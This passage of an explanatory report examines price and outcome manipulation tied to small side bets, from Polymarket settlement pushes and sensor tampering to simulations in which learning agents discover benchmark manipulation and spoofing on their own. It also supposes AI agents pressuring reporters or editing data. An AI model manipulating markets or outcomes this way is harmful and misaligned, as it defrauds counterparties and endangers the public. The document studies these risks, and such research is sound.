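A more basic problem is that these wallets were selected for having made money in the labelled rounds. Some of the 243,000 wallets will have done that by luck, and lucky wallets would also break even elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that a trader could pass its test by luck or by using unrelated information.

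The paper contains a rough check on how much profit selection could produce by itself. For the 79 days after the rule change, the authors labelled rounds by order flow over the whole final minute, then applied the same test to wallets. This picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million of profit, at a time when there was little other sign of manipulation. In the 79 days before the change, the original test had picked out 921 wallets with $7.4 million. Trading volume per round was about a third lower after the change, which explains some of the difference. Still, luck and selection seem unlikely to account for most of the $8.2 million.

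### Fifteen minutes

In the June version of the paper, Dai and colleagues proposed longer contracts as the remedy. Their evidence came from the fifteen-minute contract, which settled on the same oracle and was the most heavily traded contract of this type before February. To separate the contract's effect from any effect of the quarter-hour itself, they compared quarter-hour closes with other five-minute marks, before and after the contract launched. Final order flow rose by only 7%, and they found no sign of a reversal.

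An appendix to the November version complicates this. In 132 rounds between February and April, the fifteen-minute contract was still undecided as the round ended, while the five-minute contract closing at the same moment was already decided. The final jump in order flow was about three times as large in those rounds as in rounds where both contracts were already decided. Price reversals were also larger when the fifteen-minute contract was undecided.

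So by then, traders may have been pushing the fifteen-minute contract too. Perhaps few had thought of doing this until the five-minute contract gave them practice. A longer contract probably still helps, because fewer rounds come down to the last seconds. About 4% of fifteen-minute rounds were undecided ten seconds before the close, compared with 6% of five-minute rounds. But the weak effect before February may be due as much to traders' inexperience as to the extra ten minutes.

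### Sixty seconds

The change of settlement rule is better evidence. Polymarket replaced the single closing price with a 30-second average on 7 August 2026, and then with a 60-second average on 14 August. Averaging made a ten-second push worth much less. The rules for a contract that expired on 16 August, copied on the website Orrery, list Chainlink's 60-second average as the source.

In the 79 days before the 60-second average began, the final jump in order flow was 3.3 times as large in undecided rounds as in others. In the 79 days after, there was no detectable difference. The price reversals in undecided rounds also disappeared, and late bursts no longer helped the underdog, as the table shows. Manipulators could have spread their orders over the whole minute instead, but Dai and colleagues found little evidence that they did.

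The 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in labelled rounds before the change made only $8,000 in such rounds afterwards. This drop is not decisive, because wallets that had merely been lucky would also have stopped winning. The disappearance of the pattern from Binance is more convincing, because those trades were not selected by who profited.

Publicity may have contributed. Bloomberg reported the study on 15 July and Polymarket announced the new rule on 30 July, so a manipulator had reasons to stop other than the rule. To separate the effects of publicity and the rule, one could check whether the bursts had already faded between 15 July and 6 August, when the study was public but the old rule still applied.

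### What else could cause the bursts?

Many trading programs place orders at round times, and every five-minute contract closes at a round time. Dai and colleagues found small spikes in Binance trading at the end of each minute, which they attribute to such programs. But these programs would also have placed orders before February, and they would place them whether or not a bet's outcome was close. Their schedules don't explain a change in August either.

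Hedging by dealers who have sold Up contracts is harder to rule out. According to the paper, these dealers' possible losses were too small to explain buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin. As the last ten seconds began in the rounds with upward bursts, they were short only about 1,350 contracts, so they could lose at most about $1,400.

This argument is weaker than it looks. In the last seconds of a close round, a 2.5-basis-point rise in Bitcoin could plausibly raise a contract's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. A dealer short 1,350 contracts would then lose $540, and would need to hold about $2.2 million of Bitcoin to offset that loss, so a textbook hedge would be about as large as the burst. Averaging would shrink that hedge too, so the August change doesn't distinguish hedging from manipulation. The paper's argument from nearly decided rounds, where dealers have little to hedge, is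 also weakened by the even split between favourites and underdogs.

The timing of the orders is better evidence against hedging. Dealers built up their short position throughout the round, yet with 85 seconds left, cumulative net buying on Binance was still about zero. Dealers hedging that position should have bought some Bitcoin by then. Hedging would also be a poor bargain, because a dealer would have to pay trading fees on $2.2 million of Bitcoin to avoid a loss of at most $1,400. Hedging may explain part of the burst in close rounds, but probably not most of it.

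Dai and colleagues couldn't show that the wallets that won on Polymarket had placed the orders on Binance. Their Binance data give the price, size and direction of each trade, but not who made it. Polymarket's blockchain shows the wallet behind each bet without naming its owner, and one person can have many wallets. Someone with access to Binance's customer records, such as the exchange or a regulator, might be able to connect the bets to the orders.

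### Mango Markets

The best-known earlier case took place in October 2022 on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by automated contracts. Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts there to take both sides of a large futures position in MNGO, the exchange's own token. He then bought the token on other exchanges, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. The paper gains on the futures let one of his accounts borrow about $110 million of other customers' deposits, which he withdrew. He later publicly said he was involved and called it a legal trading strategy.

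Eisenberg had a very large stake in a token that few people traded, so he could move its price a long way for little money. The Polymarket bets were small and Bitcoin's market is deep, so traders could move Bitcoin's price by only a few basis points and had to do it at the right moment. The Mango case therefore shows that traders will move a price to profit from a linked position, but not that a small bet can make moving a large market worthwhile.

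In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He ruled that New York was the wrong place to try the two commodities charges, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved that he made a false statement to Mango. Eisenberg has no criminal conviction for the Mango trades unless an appeals court reverses that decision or prosecutors win a new trial elsewhere.

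Nobody has publicly identified an AI agent in either case. On Polymarket, the precise timing of orders at all hours suggests software, but an ordinary script can place an order ten seconds before a deadline. A wallet address doesn't show whether a person, a script or an AI agent controls it.

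## What happens when the payoff depends on a sensor, a report or a physical system?

To win a bet on a thermometer or a news report, someone needs access to the instrument or influence over the person who writes the report, not $1.7 million of Bitcoin orders. In one case a man used bombs. As far as anyone has shown, people rather than AI agents carried out all the manipulation described here.

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

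Polymarket lists daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them on readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national forecaster Météo-France. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's temperature reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, setting the day's high both times. On 15 April the reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. No other station in the area recorded the spike.

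On 6 April, an account less than 30 days old won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 on 21°C, DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reported. On 15 April, another trader bet $119 against the expected high of 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. That bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), and the trader later deleted the account.

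The trader made a profit of $21,398 on $119. Each contract that would pay a dollar cost about half a cent, because other bettors thought the day's high was settled. Such lopsided odds would usually rule out manipulating the price behind a Bitcoin contract, but moving a weather station's reading by five degrees may cost little more than moving it by one. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, told DL News that a portable heat source could do it within minutes. A manipulator can therefore wait until the contract is nearly worthless and buy a large position for very little money.

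The settlement rule made this easier because a short spike can set a daily high, whereas an extra 5°C lasting 12 minutes would have added only about 0.04°C to a 24-hour average. The terms of an earlier Paris contract, copied on the website Struct, also exclude any revision made after the day's data are final, so a later correction by Météo-France wouldn't have changed who won.

Outsiders noticed the spikes. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged both. Polymarket traders also questioned the results. Hallali was watching because his firm certifies insurance that pays out on the same station's readings. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. On 19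 April Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport.

The tampering is fairly well established, because Météo-France cited physical findings on an instrument as well as the odd data, but the method has not been established. *Hacking Polymarket* (Schneier, 2026) describes gamblers using hair dryers on weather sensors, but the hair dryer began as speculation on internet forums. None of these news reports names a suspect or shows that the winning bettors touched the sensor. A winner could instead have seen the jump in the live readings and bought contracts before other bettors noticed.

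Bettors staked about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, so the false readings cost some of them money. Pilots and air traffic controllers use data from the same station for takeoffs, landings and choosing runways. The reports mention no affected flights, but whoever heated the sensor had no way to ensure that flights would be unaffected.

### A missile and a 150-word report

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. Polymarket users could bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract's rules excluded intercepted missiles, so his report favoured people who had bet "Yes". People who had bet "No" wanted him to write that only fragments had fallen.

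In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes what the gamblers tried. The first emails politely asked for a correction. Someone circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree to one. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. A man calling himself Haim then sent threats that mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood and family, and wrote that if Fabian cost his group $900,000, they would spend at least that much to "finish" him.

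Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was. But he told The Washington Post that he had considered changing it because the detail didn't really matter (*A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*, 2026). One weakness of using news reports to settle bets is that a reporter has little reason to defend, or even recheck, a minor detail on which strangers have staked large sums.

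Fabian couldn't have decided the bet alone. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, so a changed report would have been evidence for the voters. The dispute also drew in more money, so the reward for influencing the account of the event kept growing after the event was over. The Post found about $200,000 at stake at the end of 10 March, and another $7 million arrived while people argued about what had landed. Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million.

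The Post reviewed messages from Haim. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned accounts. Nobody has publicly established who Haim is or whether he had $900,000 at risk. The Post listed possible winnings on "No", and the largest were about $400,000 for each of two accounts. Fabian remains confident that a warhead hit the ground, citing the size of the blast and confirmation from the Israeli military. On 16 March, Polymarket was still taking bets on the answer.

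Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) treats the episode as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to game it. For AI agents, the bettors' methods matter as much as their motive, because they used emails, chat messages, a forged image and a phone call, all of which an agent with ordinary communication tools could produce.

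### An edit to a war map

The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that journalists and officials consult. In November 2025 Polymarket used the map to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. The answer depended on whether the map showed a particular road junction under Russian control.

Late on the 15th, the map changed to show a Russian advance across the junction. After the bet settled as "Yes", the advance disappeared from the map. The technology news site 404 Media reported that some bettors had made more than 300 times their money. The institute acknowledged that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" overnight, and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began.

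The false edit is established, but the motive is inferred from its timing and location. The institute's statement didn't identify who made the edit or link it to a bet. If the purpose was to win a bet, the person needed only access to edit the map, either their own or through someone else's login. The false advance was visible for a matter of hours and had no known military consequence.

### The bombing of the Dortmund team bus

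Borussia Dortmund is a German football club whose shares trade on the stock exchange. On 11 April 2017 three bombs exploded beside its team bus as the players left their hotel for a Champions League match. The blasts broke defender Marc Bartra's wrist and injured a police officer.

The bomber was a 28-year-old electrician who had used a loan of about €40,000 to help buy put options on the club's shares. These contracts gain value when the share price falls. Prosecutors calculated that he would have made about €500,000 if the shares had dropped from more than €5 to €1. Early press estimates put his possible gain at up to €3.9 million.

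The shares fell by only a few per cent, far less than he had expected, but his mistake did not protect the people on the bus. An attacker who overestimates the payoff can still attack when his stake is below the break-even level, and he may do the full damage while gaining almost nothing.

Letters left at the scene suggested an Islamist terrorist attack. Investigators found the bomber through the unusual options purchases, some of which he had made over the hotel's internet connection. He admitted planting the bombs but said he only wanted to cause fear. In November 2018 a Dortmund court rejected that claim, convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

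### Electricity markets

In US wholesale electricity markets, prices can differ between places when the power lines connecting them are full. Traders don't need to own a power station to bet on the gap between the price set a day ahead and the price on the day. Researchers have asked whether an intruder could make such bets profitable.

In *Integrity Data Attacks in Power Market Operations* (2011), Xie, Mo and Sinopoli studied an attacker who takes a position a day ahead, then corrupts meter readings so that the grid operator's software miscalculates which lines are full and produces different prices. They assumed that the attacker knows the network, can alter the right meters and can avoid the operator's error checks. They tested the attack on a small standard grid model.

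*MaMIoT* (Shekari, Irvene, Cardenas and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who uses many hacked appliances, such as air conditioners, to change total electricity demand slightly and move the price in a trader's favour. This assumes that the attacker has already taken over the appliances and can predict how the price will respond. The team only simulated the attack, using real data from the New York and California markets. In a 2020 conference talk on the work, they estimated that a trader could gain up to about $24 million a year, and that an attacker who wanted to harm the economy could cause about $350 million in damage.

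Neither team tested its attack on a live grid. In both designs, the attacker has to keep the disturbance small to avoid notice. A blackout would bring in investigators and might halt the market that was supposed to pay the attacker. The main harm is therefore that other people pay the wrong price for power.

Traders have influenced physical supply by simpler means. Recorded phone calls later revealed that in January 2001, during California's power crisis, the energy company Enron asked the operator of a Las Vegas power plant to find a reason to shut down. The plant went offline on a day when rolling blackouts hit northern California. Losing one plant may not have caused the blackouts, and Enron's stake in power prices was large. But the request shows that a company with a financial interest in the price was willing to cut supply during a shortage.

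A grid can also be harmed without an attacker. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) work through a scenario in which AI trading agents make electricity prices volatile by herding, or learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The scenario is hypothetical, and the danger comes from many agents interacting rather than from one agent with a side bet.

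### Comparing the stakes with the harm

| Case | Stake and possible gain | Push | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris weather station, 2026 | $119 for a profit of $21,398; $735 for nearly $14,000 | Suspected heating of a sensor | Bettors' losses; false data at a major airport | Weather enthusiasts, traders, an insurance specialist |
| Missile report, 2026 | $900,000, according to the man making threats | Requests, forgery, an offer of money, death threats | Threats to a reporter and his family | The reporter |
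| Ukraine war map, 2025 | Some bets returned over 300 times the stake; link to the edit unproven | Unauthorised edit | False front line for some hours | Observers of the map and the bet |
| Dortmund bus, 2017 | About €40,000 borrowed; about €500,000 hoped for | Three bombs | Two people injured, 28 attempted murders | Investigators, through the options trades |
| Electricity demand, simulated | Up to about $24 million a year | Small changes in demand | Wrong prices for other buyers and sellers | Nobody, as it was a simulation |

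These cases are good evidence that a small stake can lead someone to do disproportionate harm, but much weaker evidence that small stakes will bring down large systems. None of the four real pushes in the table did lasting damage to a system that many people depend on, although the bombs could easily have killed people.

One reason is that betting markets on such outcomes are often thin. On the day before the second Paris spike, a contract on a high of 15°C had attracted 417 traders and $35,000 in trades, according to Struct. Nobody can win a million dollars from a market that size, so the winnings can't cover the cost of an expensive manipulation, such as breaking into a grid operator's systems from scratch. Large bets also attract attention. Betting on each of the two suspicious Paris days was more than double the usual amount.

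This protection is weakening as the markets grow. Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather contracts is up 500% in a year and on pace for $1.1 billion annually, though that is still only about $3 million a day across all the contracts. The bets settle on weather readings, and somebody in Paris seems to have controlled one. Gil's headline nevertheless describes these markets as "nearly impossible to insider trade", on the grounds that people have little control over the weather itself.

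Physical barriers matter more for software than for people. An AI agent can't stand beside a thermometer or plant a bomb. It would need a connected device or a person willing to act for it, and a person costs money, may refuse and can testify. But an agent can send messages and edit online data directly. Its first successful manipulation outside a market would therefore probably resemble the pressure on Fabian or the edit to the war map.

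A manipulator also has little reason to go further than the settlement rule requires. Whoever tampered with the Paris sensor had nothing to gain from a reading of 40°C, which would have been easier to spot. Because large changes are easier to spot, clumsy attempts are probably overrepresented among the known cases. If someone had added half a degree on a warm afternoon when the temperature was already close to the next whole number, comparison with neighbouring stations might not have revealed it. Unlike a catastrophe, small manipulations could go unnoticed even if they were common.

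The argument from restraint fails when the contract pays out on the disaster itself. Paddison (2026) reported in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* that prediction markets already take bets on wildfires, and that experts warn these could lead to disaster. Starting a fire costs almost nothing, so winnings from even a thin market could cover it, and the person who starts it can't control how far it spreads. An agent would still need someone to start the fire, but it could pay them from its winnings.

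## Do AI agents discover this strategy without being told?

AI agents have discovered this strategy in simulated markets. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave trading programs the single goal of making money, along with an outside contract whose value depended on the market's average price. The programs learned to trade at a loss to move that average, because the contract gained more than the trades lost. Other teams have found learning agents that manipulate prices differently, but those agents made their money inside the market they manipulated. They didn't have to connect a loss in one place with a gain in another, as an agent with an outside contract must.

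### How a reward becomes a strategy

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes a simple version called Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each situation. Suppose the cell for buying after a price rise holds 100, and the program gives new experience a weight of one tenth. If the program buys and the result is worth 200, the cell changes to 110. Early on, the program often picks actions at random to find out what they do. As its estimates improve, it experiments less and mostly picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The table holds only expected payoffs, so it doesn't distinguish lawful ways of earning them from unlawful ones.

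A table gets too big when each situation includes dozens of prices and quantities, so researchers use a neural network to estimate the payoffs instead. They call this *deep* reinforcement learning.

### The Michigan experiments

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a market, much like a stock exchange, for a single security. Traders post offers to buy or sell one unit at a stated price. The offers wait in an *order book*, and a trade takes place when a new offer matches a waiting one. A run lasts 10,000 time steps. Each trader arrives about 50 times, at random moments, and each time cancels any offer still waiting and posts a new one. The security's underlying value drifts around 100,000, and traders see only noisy observations of it.

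Ten of the eleven traders are *background traders*, who have private reasons to hold more or less of the security and no interest in the benchmark. They follow a zero-intelligence rule, which means they don't reason about what the other traders are doing. Each estimates what a unit is worth to it, then asks for a random profit margin of up to 1,000. But the background traders can choose how much of that margin to give up for an immediate trade, and the researchers looked for combinations of choices in which no trader would gain by changing only its own choice.

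The benchmark is the *volume-weighted average price*, which in this market is simply the average price of all the units traded during the run. The researchers chose it because earlier theory had found it fairly hard to distort. The eleventh trader has outside holdings tied to this average, and its payoff is

*V* + *ψβ*

where *V* is what it makes from trading, *β* is the benchmark and *ψ* is the size of the outside holdings, either +40 or −40 units. With +40 it gains from a high average, and with −40 from a low one. No trader may be more than 10 units up or down in the market itself, so the outside stake is four times the largest position that the trader could build there.

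In this first version, the researchers wrote the manipulation themselves. The trader could shift its offers by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that helped its outside holdings. With a shift of 2,500 and holdings of +40, it would bid between 1,500 and 2,500 more than it thought a unit was worth. The researchers varied how much the security's value moved and how clearly the traders could see it, and in every setting they found an equilibrium in which the trader chose 2,500. It made less from trading than an honest trader would have, but its outside holdings more than covered the difference. It didn't choose 5,000, presumably because the extra movement in the benchmark wasn't worth the extra cost.

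*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) then added strategies that a program had learned for itself. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes two kinds of learner, which the team trained separately. A *deep Q-network* chooses from a fixed list of actions and uses a neural network in place of the table. *Deep deterministic policy gradient* chooses from a continuous range, using one network to propose an action and another to estimate the profit from that action. Both learners had profit as their only objective, and nobody instructed them to move the benchmark.

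Both learned to do it anyway. They traded heavily at a loss, which moved the average price, and they gained more on the contract than they lost on the trades. The two methods work differently, so a quirk in one can't explain the result. A person who traded this way on purpose would plausibly have broken US manipulation law, which requires intent. Rauterberg's example of such a contract is an agreement to sell a large block of shares to an acquirer at the closing price on a set day. It closely resembles the deal between Boesky and Gulf & Western.

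An invented run shows how the sums work. Suppose 20 units change hands at 100,000 each, except that the agent pays 1,500 too much for five of them. It loses 7,500 on those trades. The average price rises by 375, so the 40 outside units gain 15,000, and the agent finishes 7,500 ahead. Now suppose 100 units change hands. The same five purchases raise the average by only 75, the outside units gain 3,000, and the agent finishes 4,500 behind. (Both sums ignore any effect that the purchases have on the prices of other trades.)

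The Michigan agents therefore had a large stake in a small market. The experiments are good evidence that a program can discover the link between its trades and an outside contract, but they didn't test whether a small stake could make it worthwhile to move a much larger market. The case for that rests on the arithmetic of all-or-nothing contracts and the Polymarket evidence.

The background traders did better when the eleventh trader manipulated, because it overpaid. Rauterberg points out that they would have no reason to report it. The losers were people outside the market who held the other side of the contract and could not see the trades. Trading also became less efficient, because units went to a trader who valued them less than the price it paid. If the contract only transfers money between its holders, that lost efficiency is the net loss to everyone combined.

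### What the reward includes

If *ψ* is zero, the payoff is only trading profit. The agent in the invented run then loses 7,500 by overpaying, whether 20 units change hands or 100. A learner that tried overpaying would score lower and learn to stop, even if the order book, the other traders and the learning method stayed the same. Manipulation is worth learning because the reward includes the outside holdings.

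A company can start rewarding this strategy without noticing. Suppose a bank trains an agent to buy shares for clients and scores it on how cheaply it buys. The bank also holds contracts that gain when the day's average share price is high. Training won't teach the agent to raise the average, because that would lower its score. Then a manager who wants the agent to serve the whole firm changes the score to the bank's total profit for the day. The score now includes gains on the contracts, so the agent may learn to overpay for shares to raise the average.

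The agent doesn't need to see the contracts to learn this. If they always gain from a high price, the score alone is enough to teach it to push upwards. If they gain from a high price on some days and a low price on others, it also needs some clue about which kind of day it is, or the lessons will cancel out. (The Michigan team treated upward and downward manipulation as separate settings.)

In the Michigan market, the benchmark didn't exist until the run was over, so a learner had to connect a bad trade at step 500 with a payment after step 10,000. Reinforcement learning can do this because its estimate of an action's value includes later rewards, but only those that arrive before scoring stops. If the bank closes its books at five o'clock and the contracts settle the next morning, that day's score includes the trading loss but not the gain.

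So a narrow reward offers real protection against an agent that learns only from its score, but less against one that also takes instructions in words. A bank could train an agent on purchase costs alone and then, after deploying it, tell it to do whatever makes the bank better off.

### Agents that profit inside one market

An agent with no outside stake has a harder time profiting, because trading to move a price normally loses money on its own. The agent needs a weakness in the market, such as prices that respond unevenly to orders of different sizes, or other traders who follow trends or read posts.

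In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, the market's weakness is how its price responds to order size. An order's lasting effect on the price grows much more slowly than the order itself. In the paper's main settings, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. The agent has 21 trading steps and must start and finish with no holdings.

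Suppose buying one unit raises the price by one cent. An agent that buys ten units one at a time pays the starting price for the first, a cent more for the second, and so on, for a total of 45 cents above the starting price. The price is now up ten cents. If the agent sells all ten in a single order at that price, it receives 100 cents above the starting price, because the lasting fall comes only after the sale. Its profit is 55 cents, minus the cost of selling so much at once. The paper proves that some round trips of this kind stay profitable after that cost.

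A learner still has to find profitable manipulations, and real data are limited and noisy. The paper therefore compares two methods, giving both the same amount of data. The conventional method starts with the correct formula for how prices move and estimates the numbers in it from a sample of simulated trades. The other, deep deterministic policy gradient, is the continuous method from Michigan and has no formula. In a calm market the conventional method did better because its estimates were almost exact. In a moderately volatile market the learner did better, even with quite little data. In a very volatile market neither method found a profitable manipulation. The learner could exploit a market without being given the formula, but only if it could detect its own effect on the price through the noise.

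In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) set one large investor against 20,000 simulated small traders who tend to buy after the price has risen. A network with only 530 adjustable numbers controls the investor. The researchers generated many versions of the network, kept the ones whose portfolios had grown most after 2,000 trading days, varied those, and repeated the process, rather than using reinforcement learning in the usual step-by-step sense.

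The resulting investor repeated a slow pump-and-dump. It bought for about 26 days, then spent 38 days pushing the price up by buying and selling at the same time. It sold over the next 130 days and waited about 28 more before starting again. It made a profit in all 20 test runs, averaging 37.7% over 2,000 trading days (about eight years), or only around 4% a year. Its stake was also large, peaking at nearly 15% of the shares.

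Here too, the sustained cycles depended on price impact not being proportional to order size. In the main model, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. When Zhou and colleagues made impact proportional, the sustained cycles disappeared from their equations. Removing the small traders' herding did not stop the cycles.

Itay Goldstein summarises two working papers, written with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, on settings with several learning agents. In the one on manipulation, the agents use a form of Q-learning that can plan, so they anticipate how the market will develop as well as react to what has already happened. Some of the other traders are momentum traders, who buy because the price is rising. When good news raises the asset's true value, the agents keep buying beyond that value, the momentum traders follow, and the agents sell to them before the price settles back.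 The planning agents coordinated this rise and fall without exchanging messages. Agents that could only react didn't behave like this.

The companion paper, on collusion, is relevant to developers who run many copies of one agent. Its agents trade on private information about an asset. If they all trade aggressively, they reveal the information through the price and reduce one another's profits, so a cartel would hold back. When the market had little noise, the agents learned to hold back too, because a price move past a certain threshold triggered a burst of aggressive trading that punished everyone. They also held back when there was a lot of noise, but for a different reason. A few unlucky losses had made them permanently avoid aggressive trading, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". At moderate noise, the agents competed.

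Kumar and Seppi showed that competition among manipulators should drive their profits to zero. If copies of an agent can learn not to compete, some of that profit might survive, along with the incentive to keep manipulating. This is a guess from a related case, since the collusion experiment was about private information and its agents had no contract to settle.

In *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea (2023) works out when a learning algorithm will take up *spoofing*, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His test on Nasdaq data indicates that conditions there are conducive to an algorithm learning to spoof.

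### An agent that trades and posts

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* comes closest to the case of the marketing agent with 300 accounts, because the trading agent can influence a price with words. The experiment replays five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. About every 30 seconds, the learning agent produces two numbers. One sets how many shares to buy or sell, and the other sets the mood of a social media post about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then writes the post. About once a minute, a second trader runs a sample of posts through a program that classifies their tone, and buys or sells accordingly.

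The agent's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio, and nobody told it what the second number does. The paper compares 180 runs in which the agent's posts reached the other trader with 180 in which the agent could only trade. With posts, the agent's average profit per session rose 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. The paper concludes that the agent learned to steer the other trader through its posts.

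The effect may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a 50% gain suggests. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per session, so almost all of the agent's extra $270 must have come from elsewhere. Most other orders in the market were historical and couldn't react to the agent. Results also varied by thousands of dollars from run to run, with about 20 runs per security in each condition. If those runs were independent, the $270 would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, which could be luck. The comparison may be somewhat more precise than that, because the same five days appear in both conditions. The paper also measured these profits on the same trading period the agent had trained on.

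The agent's money was in the same stock that it posted about, so this was an ordinary pump-and-dump rather than a side bet. The part of the system that earned the reward could not process language, and the language model that wrote the posts had no information about the agent's holdings. Someone who checked the language model's instructions would have found a request for an opinionated post about Apple, and would have needed the trading records as well to recognise manipulation.

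### How much carries over to real agents

A long-standing worry about economic experiments is that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in real life. Goldstein defends simulations like these by arguing that this worry is unlikely to arise for AI agents, "as they do not know the difference between the two".

He is right that a table of payoffs gives the same action for the same inputs wherever it runs. But whether a result from a simulated market holds in a real one also depends on the market. The Michigan background traders never suspected anything, unlike the wary dealers in the model by Dai and colleagues. An agent trained among trusting traders could lose money among suspicious ones, at least until it retrained.

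The Michigan reward also had no penalty, so *pF* in the earlier inequality was zero. A fine would make pushing less attractive, but a learner can only respond to fines it experiences. If surveillance catches one push in 300, an agent may make hundreds of profitable pushes before its first penalty. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* reports that an earlier experiment by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues did vary the penalties. But that experiment gave its agent a ready-made list of honest and manipulative actions, so the agent only had to learn when to use them.

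Field data can't yet settle the matter, because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

A learning agent could easily notice the effect of the Bitcoin push from the earlier example, in which a $3 million purchase raised the chance of winning 20,000 contracts from 0.45 to 0.85. On average, it would win 17 of 20 rounds with the purchase and 9 of 20 similar rounds without it. Luck alone would seldom produce so large a gap. About 6% of Polymarket's five-minute rounds, or roughly 17 a day, were still undecided ten seconds before the close, so the agent could collect those 40 rounds in two or three days.

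Trying the push in the first place would be much harder. The agent would have to hold the contracts, wait for a close round, and spend $3 million on another exchange in the last few seconds. Random experiments would rarely combine all three. The Michigan agents didn't face this difficulty because they could only trade in the market that set the benchmark, so almost any experiment was likely to nudge the benchmark. An agent that can also send email, post messages and open accounts can affect far more systems, but many more of the combinations it could try are useless.

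Language models differ most from the learners in these experiments in how they could discover this strategy. A model that has read about LIBOR, Mulheren and Polymarket doesn't need to discover it by chance, since people have described it in detail. The model might also recognise the scheme as manipulation and refuse, which a network with 530 numbers can't do. Goldstein's argument applies poorly to language models, because a model that reads its surroundings may notice signs that it is in a simulation and act differently there.

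None of these experiments gives a language model a side stake and lets it decide what to do, so the results don't show how often such an agent would attempt manipulation. The only language models in them wrote and classified posts for other programs. But the results do make it implausible for a firm to claim that an agent would manipulate only if asked to, because in the Michigan experiment a profit target that included the contract was enough to produce manipulation.

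## Do deployed AI agents have both the stake and the reach?

Some deployed AI agents have both a stake and wide reach, at least on a small scale. Customers of one US brokerage have opened more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents, and some of the agents that can use such accounts can also write software and work with other online services. It is less clear how many can affect the specific thing their money depends on. The accounts are also small on average, so they could fund only inexpensive attempts to influence it.

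### Agents with money

In late May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to its app. A customer funds a separate account and gives the agent a strategy. The agent can then trade without a human approving each order, The Information reported. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. By September the number had passed 150,000, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). In October Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million (Chinese transcript of the call in 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026).

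These are Robinhood's own figures, and some open accounts may be idle. The $250 million is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform. Dividing the $250 million by 150,000 accounts gives an average of roughly $1,700, but the two figures come from different months, and a few large accounts may hold much of the money.

Other companies offer similar services. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro, and notes that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced "Coinbase for Agents" in June. Robinhood's agents could already trade shares and options. A US option contract usually covers 100 shares, so $50 of options can give an agent exposure to $5,000 of stock.

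Robinhood limits the agent to the money the customer deposits in the agent's account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This limits how much the agent can lose, but not how much the customer could gain if the agent pushed a share price. The Information also reported that the agent can analyse the holdings in the customer's other Robinhood accounts. An agent with $1,700 to trade might therefore know that the customer owns $200,000 of one company's shares. If the customer has told the agent to make them richer, those shares are part of its stake.

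Home-built agents may have no such limit. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents based on large language models, seven of them with published code. None of the seven enforced a position limit outside the language model. None could send a real order either, so anyone who deploys one has to build that part and could add a limit then.

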